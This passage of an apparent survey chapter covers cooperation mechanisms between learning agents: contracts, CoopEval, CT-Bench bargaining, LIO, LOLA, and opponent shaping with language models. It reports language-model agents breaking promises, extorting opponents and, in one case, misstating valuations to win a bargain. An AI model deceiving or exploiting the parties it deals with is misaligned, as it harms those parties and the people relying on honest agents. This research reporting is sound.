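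In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the best total is −2, and the other player gets −2 if it refuses the contract. The proposer can add a signing payment of 1 from the other player, which leaves the proposer with 0 and the other player still with −2. In the running example, the proposer would get 5 and the other player 1. If the other player refused because it gained nothing, the proposer could offer slightly more, so in equilibrium the other player accepts.

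This part of the proof assumes that agents accept any contract that makes them better off, which is an extra assumption when they vote at the same time. If two of them refuse, neither can get the contract accepted by changing its own vote, so a group that refuses every contract is also in equilibrium. Asking the agents one after another would remove the problem, because the last to answer would know that its vote was decisive.

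Having agents take turns proposing contracts could divide the gains more evenly, but Christoffersen and colleagues show that welfare can then fall short of the maximum. An agent may steer the game towards a state where it would do well without a contract, because the next proposer must then offer it more. They suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this may reduce welfare. A milder option would be to choose the proposer by lottery once, before play. This would equalise the agents' expected shares of the gain and keep a single proposer, though one agent would still take the whole gain in each game.

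### Training agents to use contracts

The set of all possible transfer rules is far too large for a learning agent to search. For their experiments, Christoffersen and colleagues wrote a type of contract for each game by hand and left one number for the proposer to choose:

| Game | What the number sets | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with *n* players | Payment by each defector | 0 to *n* |
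| Public goods game | Charge for each unit that a player does not invest | 0 to 1.2 |
| Commons Harvest | Charge for eating an apple with fewer than four others near it | 0 to 10 |
| Clean Up | Payment for each piece of waste removed | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | Payment for each unit of distance that a car stays behind an ambulance | 0 to 100 |

In the public goods game, for example, four players who each invest 1 get back 1.2 each, but a player who invests alone gets back only 0.3 and so loses 0.7. A charge above 0.7 for not investing makes full investment every player's best choice.

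In Emergency Merge, cars approach a junction with an ambulance behind them. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by 1. The group does best if the cars let the ambulance pass, but the cars lose reward by waiting, so they would refuse an agreement that only required them to wait. Payments from the ambulance can make waiting worthwhile for them.

At first, the researchers used proximal policy optimisation to train agents on the whole game at once, from proposing a contract to playing under it. This worked in simple games but not in Clean Up with four or eight agents. Early in training, agents play badly under every contract, so the proposer misjudges the contracts' value and may settle on a poor one.

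Their remedy, *Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning* (MOCA), splits training into two phases. For the first 90% of training, the program imposes contracts at random and the agents learn to play under each. It then freezes their playing policies and trains only their proposals and votes, which are now based on good estimates of each contract's value.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents, running each setting five times. They compared MOCA with separate selfish learners, agents that could give gifts, and a single controller trained to choose everyone's actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, MOCA achieved far higher welfare than selfish learners or gifts. In the three larger games, it almost always did at least as well as the single controller, and often much better. The exception was Commons Harvest with two agents, where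 selfish learners did best because the map was large enough for them to stay out of each other's way.

Beating the single controller does not mean that MOCA found the best outcome, because the controller has to search through combinations of actions whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Welfare is also a poor measure of cooperation in the larger Prisoner's Dilemmas. When some players cooperate and others defect, each defector gets $n+1$ and each cooperator gets 0. Eight players therefore earn 63 in total if seven of them defect, and 64 if all cooperate.

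The experiments also relax the rule of unanimous consent. To make training easier, MOCA consults only two randomly chosen agents about each proposal, so most agents in a group of eight have no say in it. The researchers also supplied much of the solution by writing the contracts by hand. They chose eating an isolated apple as the behaviour to charge for, and the agents learned how much to charge.

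### Contracts between language models

*CoopEval* lets language models write the contract terms themselves, and compares contracts with three other ways of supporting cooperation. The players are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Each model is prompted to maximise its own points.

Two of the four games are a Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge the minimum price. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who can share the returns or keep them. The researchers add one of four mechanisms to each game:

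- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players meet new partners and see how those partners behaved before. A fuller version also shows how the partners' earlier partners behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their choice to a mediator, whose rules everyone knows and which acts according to who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

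Each model drafts a contract and votes for all the drafts it approves of. The winning draft takes effect if every model then accepts it. The models choose a mediator by a similar vote.

The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The reputation column uses the simpler version, which did better.

| Game | No mechanism | Reputation | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
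|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust Game | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best on average, but almost all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. In that game, a contract needs only one rule, a fine for not contributing, and 94% of the drafts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other players did. The Trust Game is harder because the two players have different roles and need different terms. Claude's drafts made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

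The averages also hide large differences between models. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. In the public goods game, Claude averaged less than it would have earned from mutual defection, though its results varied widely between repetitions. The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues assumes that agents refuse contracts that leave them worse off, but these models did not always refuse them.

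Such losses may shrink if users abandon models that do badly. The researchers simulated this by repeatedly increasing the share of the better-scoring models in the population. Average scores rose to nearly 1 under contracts, mediation and repetition, and fell to 0.02 with no mechanism.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts work well because they state the new incentives openly, whereas a reputation system leaves a model to work out what a partner's history implies. He also cautions that the benchmark compares particular designs, and that voting on proposals may explain some of the success of contracts and mediation. Contracts may still be too complicated for weaker models. In a Stag Hunt that the researchers ran as a check, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

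### Bargaining over terms in code and in words

The games in *CoopEval* are small enough for a contract to cover every outcome. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, test contracts in a longer game from the CT-Bench benchmark. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue chips, and both have two green chips for the corners. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and one who does not scores 0.

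The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they can also break those promises. The researchers compared this arrangement with three kinds of contract, which the players negotiate before moving:

- **Squares, in code:** the players agree who will pay for which squares, and the program makes the payments.
- **Squares, in words:** the players negotiate the same kind of deal, but a separate language model reads their conversation before each move and decides whether the deal covers it.
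- **Points, in code:** each player promises up to 20 points to the other for reaching the goal itself.

Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4, each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. On 20 boards neither player needed help, on 20 both did, and on 40 only Blue did. The last column below covers those 40 unequal boards.

| Contract | Both players reach the goal | Share of best possible total | Both score more than they could alone |
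|---|---|---|---|
| None, only promises | 60% | 77% | 0% |
| Squares, in code | 79% | 89% | 6% |
| Squares, in words | 57% | 75% | 9% |
| Points, in code | 62% | 78% | 10% |

Contracts written in words did worst in games where both players needed help. Both reached the goal in 46% of those games, against 61% with promises alone and 79% with contracts in code. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, so their terms don't explain the gap. The players needed four squares between them, so they still had to make further deals during the game. Players with a contract in words proposed fewer than half as many of these deals as players with one in code. When they turned a deal down, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, against 74% for players with a contract in code. They seem to have treated the contract as complete, even though it didn't cover all the squares they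 needed.

The model acting as judge probably did little harm. Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among the 1,155 moves it approved, though this check would not reveal moves the model wrongly rejected.

The models bargain badly on the unequal boards. Suppose Red can reach the goal in six moves with its own chips, while Blue needs one red chip. Alone, Red scores 70 and Blue scores 0. If Red supplies the chip for that square, Red scores 65 and Blue scores 75. Any payment from Blue to Red of more than 5 points, up to the limit of 20, would leave both better off than alone. But under points contracts, both players beat their solo scores on only one unequal board in ten. Copies of GPT-4.1 signed a points contract in every game but never both beat their solo scores on these boards, so reaching an agreement was not the main obstacle.

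Contracts over squares, written in code, raised Blue's average score on the unequal boards by 68% but brought Red no significant gain. Red could have profited by asking Blue to pay for blue squares on a different route, saving some of Red's own chips. This required planning the route and the contract together, and the models often settled for having each player pay for an equal number of squares. By contrast, the points contracts on 39% of the unequal boards promised points to only one player.

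Red also opened every negotiation, and it secured about 60% of the promised points even on boards where the players were equally strong. This is a milder form of the proposer's advantage in the theorem. On unequal boards, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's chips and best routes, compared with 5.1 when they could not. All six models are small or fairly old, so newer ones may bargain better.

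### What a contract requires

**Someone must observe the behaviour.** In general, a contract that punishes every departure from the plan must depend on the state and on what every agent did. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the state alone is enough if each departure leads to a state that reveals who was responsible. In Clean Up, a clean patch of river shows that somebody worked, but paying for cleaning requires knowing who did it. Their theorem does not cover games in which agents see only their surroundings.

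**Someone must enforce the payments.** In the experiments of Christoffersen and colleagues, the program changes the rewards directly, so no agent can break a contract. In CT-Bench games without enforcement, Qwen3-30B kept only 6 of its 102 promises when it moved first against GPT-4.1. It scored 51.5 on average and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. With contracts over squares written in code, Qwen3-30B scored 65.2 and GPT-4.1 scored 48.5, so enforcement helped even the model that had broken most of its promises. Outside a simulation, a platform or a court would have to enforce the payments, perhaps by holding a deposit from each agent in case it cannot pay later.

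**The payment must be worth something to the recipient.** *CoopEval* points out that a person's attachment to an object does not pass to whoever receives it. Points in a game transfer perfectly, but an agent's internal training signal has no value to another owner unless something like money backs it.

**Someone must write the terms.** If seven agents each have eight actions, a complete contract needs entries for about 2.1 million combinations of actions in every state. Basing payments on successive states instead of actions does not shorten the contract much in a gridworld, because there are so many states. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore see hand-written terms as the main obstacle to using contracts in more realistic settings, and propose that agents learn which features of a state a contract should mention. The terms must be detailed enough to reward the right behaviour but simple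 enough for agents to learn which contracts to accept.

### One share instead of many terms

Reward exchange avoids most of this writing because the agents agree on one number, the proportion of its own reward that each will keep. Nobody has to define cooperation or list the actions that count as defecting. A fixed share also rewards helpful behaviour that nobody foresaw. The players in CT-Bench signed contracts that covered too few squares, but a player with a share in the other's final score would have had some reason to pay for the missing ones.

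Contracts can target defection more precisely than reward exchange can. In the symmetrical version of the running example, a defector gains 1 regardless of group size, so a fine slightly above 1 is always enough to deter defection. When everyone cooperates, no agent pays the fine, so each keeps its whole reward. Under reward exchange, each agent in a group of seven would have to give away two thirds of its reward to get the same result, which weakens the link between an agent's work and what it receives.

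The difference is larger in Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, where players who share a fraction of their reward reach the best outcome only if they divide everything equally. A contract can instead charge each player for every unit it takes and divide the money among the others. With seven players, a charge of 3/7 per unit makes the best outcome an equilibrium, and the payments cancel because everyone takes the same amount. The players have to know the payoffs well enough to set the charge, but even at half the correct charge they would achieve 86% of the best possible welfare.

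The points contracts in CT-Bench are the closest experimental comparison to reward sharing. They gave players a simple stake in each other's success but barely improved on promises alone. The more detailed contracts over squares helped a good deal when written in code, but not when left in words. The comparison is imperfect because the points contracts gave a fixed bonus for finishing rather than a share of everything the other player earned, and players often agreed on bonuses that gave only one of them a stake.

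Simple contract terms can also be harder to check. To enforce a fixed share of rewards, the other agents must be able to verify how much reward each agent earned, whereas to enforce a payment for cleaning the river, they only need to count the waste each agent removed.

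## Learning which rewards change another agent's behaviour

Someone must decide which behaviour a contract will reward before agents can sign it. An agent could instead learn from experience which behaviour to reward, but ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this because giving a reward reduces the giver's own reward immediately and benefits the giver only much later. Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2020, handles the delay by calculating how a reward changes what the recipient learns next.

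### How LIO works

A LIO agent has two parts, which it trains separately. Its policy chooses actions in the game. Its *incentive function*, a second neural network, takes in the agent's observations and the other agents' actions and produces a reward for each of the others. Every reward lies between 0 and a maximum of 2 or 3, depending on the game. An agent can therefore reward others but not penalize them, and it cannot reward itself.

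Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and give one another the rewards that their incentive functions produce.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of its total reward, which is its game reward plus the incentives it received.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own game reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it gave away in the first.

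In the last step, agent *i* chooses the parameters $\eta_i$ of its incentive function to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r_{i,t}\Big] \;-\; \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{j \neq i} g_{ij,t}.$$

Here $\hat r_{i,t}$ is the agent's game reward at step *t* of the second episode, $g_{ij,t}$ is the reward it gave agent *j* at step *t* of the first, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the penalty for giving rewards. Incentives the agent receives do not appear, because they have already influenced its policy in step 2.

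Call the first term $J_i$. The agent's incentives affect it only by changing the other agents' policies. If $\hat\theta_j$ stands for the parameters of agent *j*'s policy after step 2, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat\theta_j\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i.$$

The second factor measures how the giver's reward would change if the recipient's policy shifted slightly. The first measures how the recipient's policy would have shifted if the incentives had been slightly different. Computing it is what researchers mean by *differentiating through another agent's update*. For a recipient that learns by policy gradient with learning rate $\beta$, it equals

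$$\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat\theta_j = \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_j} \log \pi_j(a_{j,t} \mid o_{j,t})\, \big(\nabla_{\eta_i} G_{j,t}\big)^{\top},$$

where $\pi_j(a_{j,t} \mid o_{j,t})$ is the probability that the recipient's policy gave to the action it took, and $G_{j,t}$ is everything the recipient earned from that step onwards, incentives included. A larger reward after an action makes the update strengthen that action more, and the formula works out by how much.

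The sum covers only actions the recipient took, so a giver cannot learn the value of rewarding an action the recipient never tries. Yang and colleagues therefore made every agent sometimes choose a random action.

### One update in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the running example, let A be the giver and B the recipient, and let them cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$. A gives B an amount $g_C$ if B cooperates and $g_D$ if B defects. B's expected reward is

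$$3p + (1-q) + q\,g_C + (1-q)\,g_D,$$

and its slope in $q$ is $g_C - g_D - 1$. B thus learns to cooperate more only if $g_C$ exceeds $g_D$ by more than 1, the same threshold as for gifts. One update takes B's probability of cooperating to

$$\hat q = q + \beta\,(g_C - g_D - 1).$$

In the second episode, A's expected game reward is $3\hat q + (1-\hat p)$. A's own new probability, $\hat p$, depends on what B gives A, so A's incentives matter only through $\hat q$. Raising $g_C$ by one unit raises $\hat q$ by $\beta$, which is worth $3\beta$ to A. It also adds $\alpha q$ to the charge, because A pays this incentive only when B cooperates. The slopes of A's objective are therefore

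$$3\beta - \alpha q \;\text{ in } g_C, \qquad -3\beta - \alpha(1-q) \;\text{ in } g_D.$$

The second slope is always negative, so A learns not to reward defection. The sign of the first slope depends on $\alpha$. A gains 3 from B's cooperation, but this gain is multiplied by B's learning rate because a single update changes B's behaviour only slightly.

Suppose the learning rate $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 1, so that a unit given counts as much as a unit earned. A then raises its payment only while B cooperates less than 30% of the time. Above that level A cuts the payment, and once the payment falls below 1, B begins to defect more, so the two never settle on cooperation. If $\beta$ were 0.001, A would start cutting its payment when B cooperated 0.3% of the time.

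A weight of 1 is too high here because the calculation compares the full payment with the benefit of only one learning step. B's new habit may last for hundreds of episodes, and A benefits in all of them. $\alpha$ must be at most $3\beta$ to keep A's incentive from falling at any point up to full cooperation.

Yang and colleagues found their results sensitive to this weight. If it is too large, incentives shrink to zero before the agents learn the incentives' effects. If it is zero, agents may give large rewards that achieve nothing. They used 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Clean Up. In Escape Room the weight was nominally 1, but they trained the charge with a separate copy of Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients, and used a tenth of the learning rate for the rest of the objective. In practice, therefore, a unit given didn't count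 the same as a unit earned.

### The convergence proof

The paper's appendix makes the same calculation for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. The recipient's threshold is again 1. The giver's gain is 2 instead of 3, because the other player's cooperation is worth 2 in this game. Repeating the game multiplies both updates by constants that depend on the discount factor, which changes their size but not their direction.

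The appendix proves that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the same players meet repeatedly. The proof leaves out the penalty for giving rewards. Without that penalty, every update raises the incentive for cooperating and lowers the incentive for defecting by the same fixed amount, regardless of how the players are acting. The gap between the two incentives must eventually exceed 1, and after that both players cooperate more with every update.

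The proof assumes exact gradients and players that ignore earlier rounds. A bigger limitation is that the giver's own reward isn't reduced by what it gives. The proof shows that the learning rule finds incentives that work, but the example with $\alpha = 1$ suggests that the giver might have learned something else if the full amount had been deducted from its reward.

In training, two LIO agents came close to a joint reward of −2 per round, the best possible in that game, where mutual defection gives −4. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected and rewarded its partner for cooperating, and the joint reward was about −3. The same happened in the running example when only one player committed to sharing.

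### Who pays for the incentives

The penalty in step 4 for an agent's gifts applies to its incentive function. Step 2 doesn't subtract those gifts from the reward that trains the agent's policy. Yang and colleagues argue that the penalty belongs with the incentive function because the policy doesn't choose the gifts and would learn nothing useful from being penalized for them.

However, the arrangement creates extra reward. If both players in the running example cooperate and give each other 2, each policy learns from a reward of 5, although the game awarded each player only 3. Budget-balanced gifts would have left each with 3. A paper on a rival method, *D3C* (2020), describes LIO's charge as a penalty meant to keep the budget approximately balanced. At the weight used in Clean Up, the approximation is very loose, because an agent could give away 10,000 units before the charge matched the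 value of one apple.

LIO's game rewards can still be compared with those of other methods because they exclude the gifts. The experiments can't show whether owners who paid for these incentives with real money would gain more than they spent.

### Escape Room

Escape Room can have any number of agents, $N$, each of which can be at the start, the lever or the door. An agent at the door receives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, but only if at least $M$ others are at the lever. Going to the lever gives a reward of $-1$, as does any other move while too few agents are there. Staying put gives 0. At each step, the agents announce their actions before the incentives are calculated, so an agent can reward another for going to the lever.

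The best total is 10 − 1 = 9 with two agents and one needed at the lever, and 8 with three agents and two needed. LIO agents came close to both totals over 20 runs, and they also solved a version with five agents and three at the lever. Independent learners either stayed at the start or all headed for the door, so their total was negative. Learners with a gift action remained unreliable even when they could choose the size of the gift.

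The agents that ended up at the lever received incentives for going there and almost none for other actions. Those that ended up at the door received almost none, because the others learned that rewarding them brought no benefit.

In a one-sided version, only the first agent could give incentives, and it lost reward at every step until the second, an ordinary learner, pulled the lever. The pair quickly reached a total reward near 9. But the second agent's average reward was below zero even with incentives included, so it would have done better by never moving. Early incentives had taught it to pull the lever, and because it explored less over time, it kept pulling even when the incentives no longer made up for the reward it lost by doing so.

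The giver exploits its partner without having been programmed to, because its objective includes no reason to keep rewarding the partner once the habit has formed. A formal contract would have fixed the reward in advance, whereas an incentive function can change after the recipient has adapted to it. Yang and colleagues list the recipient's inability to refuse incentives and the possible misuse of incentives as open problems.

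### Clean Up

For Clean Up, Yang and colleagues used two agents on 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 maps, with episodes of 50 steps. They removed the beam that agents can use against each other and made all agents face upwards, so an agent had to go to the river to clean it. Each agent's incentive function took as input which agents had fired a cleaning beam.

Over five runs on each map, LIO agents collected far more apples than ordinary learners or agents with inequity aversion. They did nearly as well as a single controller trained on the joint reward. One agent cleaned while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The ordinary learners cleaned too, but then competed for the apples. The comparison is disputed, since *D3C* reports that ordinary learners do well in this version of the game.

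To find out which actions the harvester rewarded, the researchers paired it with three scripted partners at different points in training. One walked about in the river, one cleaned it, and one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste. For much of training, the harvester gave significantly more reward for successful cleaning than for missed shots. After 40,000 episodes, it was rewarding missed shots as well. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had forgotten the difference because its real partner no longer missed. This fits the gradient formula, which contains no information about actions that the recipient has stopped taking. A mistaken incentive can also undo good behaviour, and in one run a reliable cleaner temporarily stopped cleaning around episode 30,000.

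### Shaping others through actions

LIO is a form of *opponent shaping*, in which an agent takes account of how its choices change what other agents learn. The idea comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), whose method is known as LOLA. A LOLA agent influences the other agent only through its actions in the game, because it has no incentive function.

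An ordinary learner A improves its expected return $V_A$ against B's current policy. A LOLA agent improves the return it expects after B's next update, assuming that B is an ordinary learner. For small updates, A's policy moves in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_A} V_A \;+\; \beta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta_B} V_A\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_A} \nabla_{\theta_B} V_B,$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the parameters of the two policies. The added term resembles LIO's gradient. It combines what A gains when B's policy shifts with how A's own policy changes the direction in which B learns.

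If the running game is played only once, the slope of B's reward in $q$ is −1 whatever A does, so this added term is zero. A therefore cannot make cooperation more attractive to B by cooperating more. LIO avoids this problem by adding $g_C$ and $g_D$ to the slope.

LOLA needs repeated play, so that A can respond to what B did before. Suppose A cooperates with probability $a$ after B has cooperated and $b$ after B has defected. If B cooperates with the same probability in every round, cooperating costs B 1 now and earns it $3\gamma(a-b)$ in the next round. B learns to cooperate when

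$$3\gamma\,(a - b) > 1.$$

With a discount factor of 0.96, the gap between $a$ and $b$ must be at least 0.35. The promise of future cooperation acts as the incentive, and A gives up chances to defect in order to offer it. The strongest policy of this kind is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move.

LOLA agents often learned to play tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. LOLA agents played consistently with tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged a reward of −1.06, compared with 21% and −1.98 for ordinary learners. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, LOLA's figures fell to 66% and −1.17.

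The researchers also mixed the two kinds of learner. With A's return first, the results were:

| | B is an ordinary learner | B uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **A is an ordinary learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **A uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An owner would do better with a LOLA agent whichever learner the other side used. The ordinary learner also benefits from meeting a LOLA agent, though less than the LOLA agent does. Foerster and colleagues then tried a learner that modelled its opponent as a LOLA agent. It gained nothing from this, and both agents did slightly worse than two standard LOLA agents.

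However, LOLA is inconsistent when both agents use it, because each assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to agents that try to force their opponent to comply, assuming that it will respond. The paper's more stable method keeps a gradient term that Foerster and colleagues dropped.

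LIO avoids part of this problem. A LIO agent's policy is an ordinary learner, so other LIO agents correctly model it as one, although they don't account for changes in its incentive function. The term that LOLA drops is zero in LIO, because an agent's incentives never enter its own game reward directly. LIO also measures the result after the recipients update, whereas LOLA predicts the update beforehand. When Yang and colleagues tested a version of LIO that did not wait for the update, it earned less and gave away more than necessary.

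LOLA agents with an added gift action solved Escape Room only occasionally, and in the one-sided version they succeeded in two of 20 runs. Gift-giving apparently remains hard to learn as an ordinary action, even for an agent that anticipates its partner's learning.

### What a giver must know about the recipient

*D3C* objects that LIO requires each agent to have access to every other agent's policy, incentive function and return, which makes the method hard to scale or decentralise. The giver needs this information to compute the first factor of the gradient, which is how a gift would alter the recipient's update. That effect depends on the policy being updated and on all the rewards that feed into the update, including gifts from third parties. Competing owners are unlikely to share this information.

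Yang and colleagues reply that a giver can estimate the recipient's policy parameters when it cannot see them. After each episode, the giver looks for the parameters that make the recipient's observed actions most likely. It then simulates the recipient's update and differentiates through the simulation. This version solved Escape Room with two and three agents, although it learned more slowly.

The giver still needs to know what the recipient observed, what game reward it received, and that it learns by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they argue that this knowledge is available wherever rewarding behaviour is feasible. To reward another agent for cleaning a river, an agent needs to see who cleaned it, but it doesn't need to know what other rewards the cleaner receives or how it learns. Escape Room is also an easy test, because every agent can see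 where all the others are.

LOLA's results suggest that agents in larger games can do worse when they have to estimate each other's parameters. In the Coin Game, two agents collect red and blue coins. Any coin gives the collector 1 point, but a coin of the other agent's colour also takes 2 points from that agent. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour, so about half were their own. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time. Those that had to estimate the parameters did so about 60% of the time, which is about a third of the improvement. Foerster and colleagues explain that many different settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't work out the true one from behaviour alone.

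An agent can also model something simpler than a whole network. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) represents the opponent by its beliefs about other players and differentiates through several rounds of updates to those beliefs. The method improved behaviour in controlled mixed-motive games. In more complex games with hidden roles, its results depended heavily on how well the agent estimated future rewards and on the size of the gradients.

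### Shaping between language models

These methods don't transfer easily to language models. The computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, and language models have billions. Researchers have therefore recently looked for ways to shape an opponent without differentiating through its update.

An agent can learn to influence an opponent by updating less often than the opponent does. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model. The opponent updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other agent, called the shaper, updated only after every five episodes, to maximise its total reward across all five. Its training therefore rewarded moves that increased its later rewards by changing what the opponent learned. The shaper received only the last pair of moves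 and a running count of earlier outcomes, and had no access to the opponent's parameters.

| Average reward per round | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Stag Hunt, where both players want the same outcome, a selfish shaper made both better off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent ended up with a tenth of what it would have received under mutual defection. The shaper cooperated often at first, then much less, held that level while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally stopped cooperating almost entirely. In the one-sided Escape Room, the shaper followed a similar pattern with payments instead of cooperation. LOLA's ordinary opponents, by contrast, ended up better off than under mutual defection.

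The shaper's goal greatly affects how much its opponent earns. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, its opponent, still playing for the ordinary payoffs, earned 2.86 per round instead of 1. All of these results come from one small model that chose between two moves by producing a single token. Still, the researchers warn that models which keep learning from their interactions could be exploited by parties with no knowledge of or control over them.

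Training without shaping can also produce agents that exploit others. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several families of models with standard reinforcement learning, and all of them became greedy. One test was Trust-and-Split, a bargaining game in which two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the players must talk to find out who values the coins more. They do best over many rounds if that player always gets all the coins. A small model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which of them valued the coins more.

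To counter this, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that needs no derivatives of the opponent's update. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out for an agent than that agent's average. Standard training strengthens actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage $u_t$. Advantage Alignment replaces $u_t$ with

$$u_t + w\gamma\, v_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} u_k,$$

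where $v_t$ is the other agent's advantage and $w$ is a weight. The sum is positive if the agent has been doing well lately, and the rule then favours actions that help the other agent. If it has been doing badly, the rule favours actions that hurt the other. Suppose an action costs the agent 1 and gives the other 3, as cooperating does in the running example. With $w = 1$ and no discounting, its value is −1 + 3 = 2 if the agent's recent advantages add up to 1, and −1 − 3 = −4 if they add up to −1. For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version that adds up the advantages of all the other agents.

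In Trust-and-Split, the average rewards per round were:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Prosocial with prosocial | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Prosocial with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Aligned with aligned | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Aligned with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Aligned with prosocial | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Piche and colleagues trained the prosocial agents on the sum of both rewards. These agents did best among themselves and worst against greedy ones. The aligned agents gave up some of that reward for protection against greedy agents, and they took some advantage of prosocial partners. When the researchers trained a new selfish agent against a fixed aligned one, it learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most reward.

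Advantage Alignment only partly answers the objection about access, because training still requires the other agents' advantages, which depend on their rewards. The finished model needs neither. The method is also somewhat unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down.

Larger language models do not necessarily do better against a skilled opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested models in a seeker-hider game against an opponent that models how other agents learn. Performance did not improve steadily with model size or reasoning effort. As seeker, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 and the 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0, though the tests also differed in their prompts and other settings.

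The ability to exploit others may nevertheless lead to cooperation when both sides have it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen rules. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to adapt during the game based on what they saw. This adaptation, known as *in-context learning*, changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters.

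The agents learned to cooperate using standard algorithms, with no model of each other's updates. Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to adapt to each opponent. A second agent, trained against a fixed copy of the first, learned to extort it, cooperating just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

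The result depended on the agents' uncertainty about their opponents. Both agents ended up defecting if the researchers removed the simple opponents or told the agents at the start whom they were playing.

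## Adjusting and trading reward shares during training

A LIO agent learns a separate reward for each action it wants to encourage, whereas an agent that shares part of its whole reward needs only one number for each partner, the share. A linear program can find good shares if the agents know all the payoffs. In most Markov games they do not, so researchers have looked for ways to let agents adjust or trade their shares while they are still learning to play.

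### The price of anarchy

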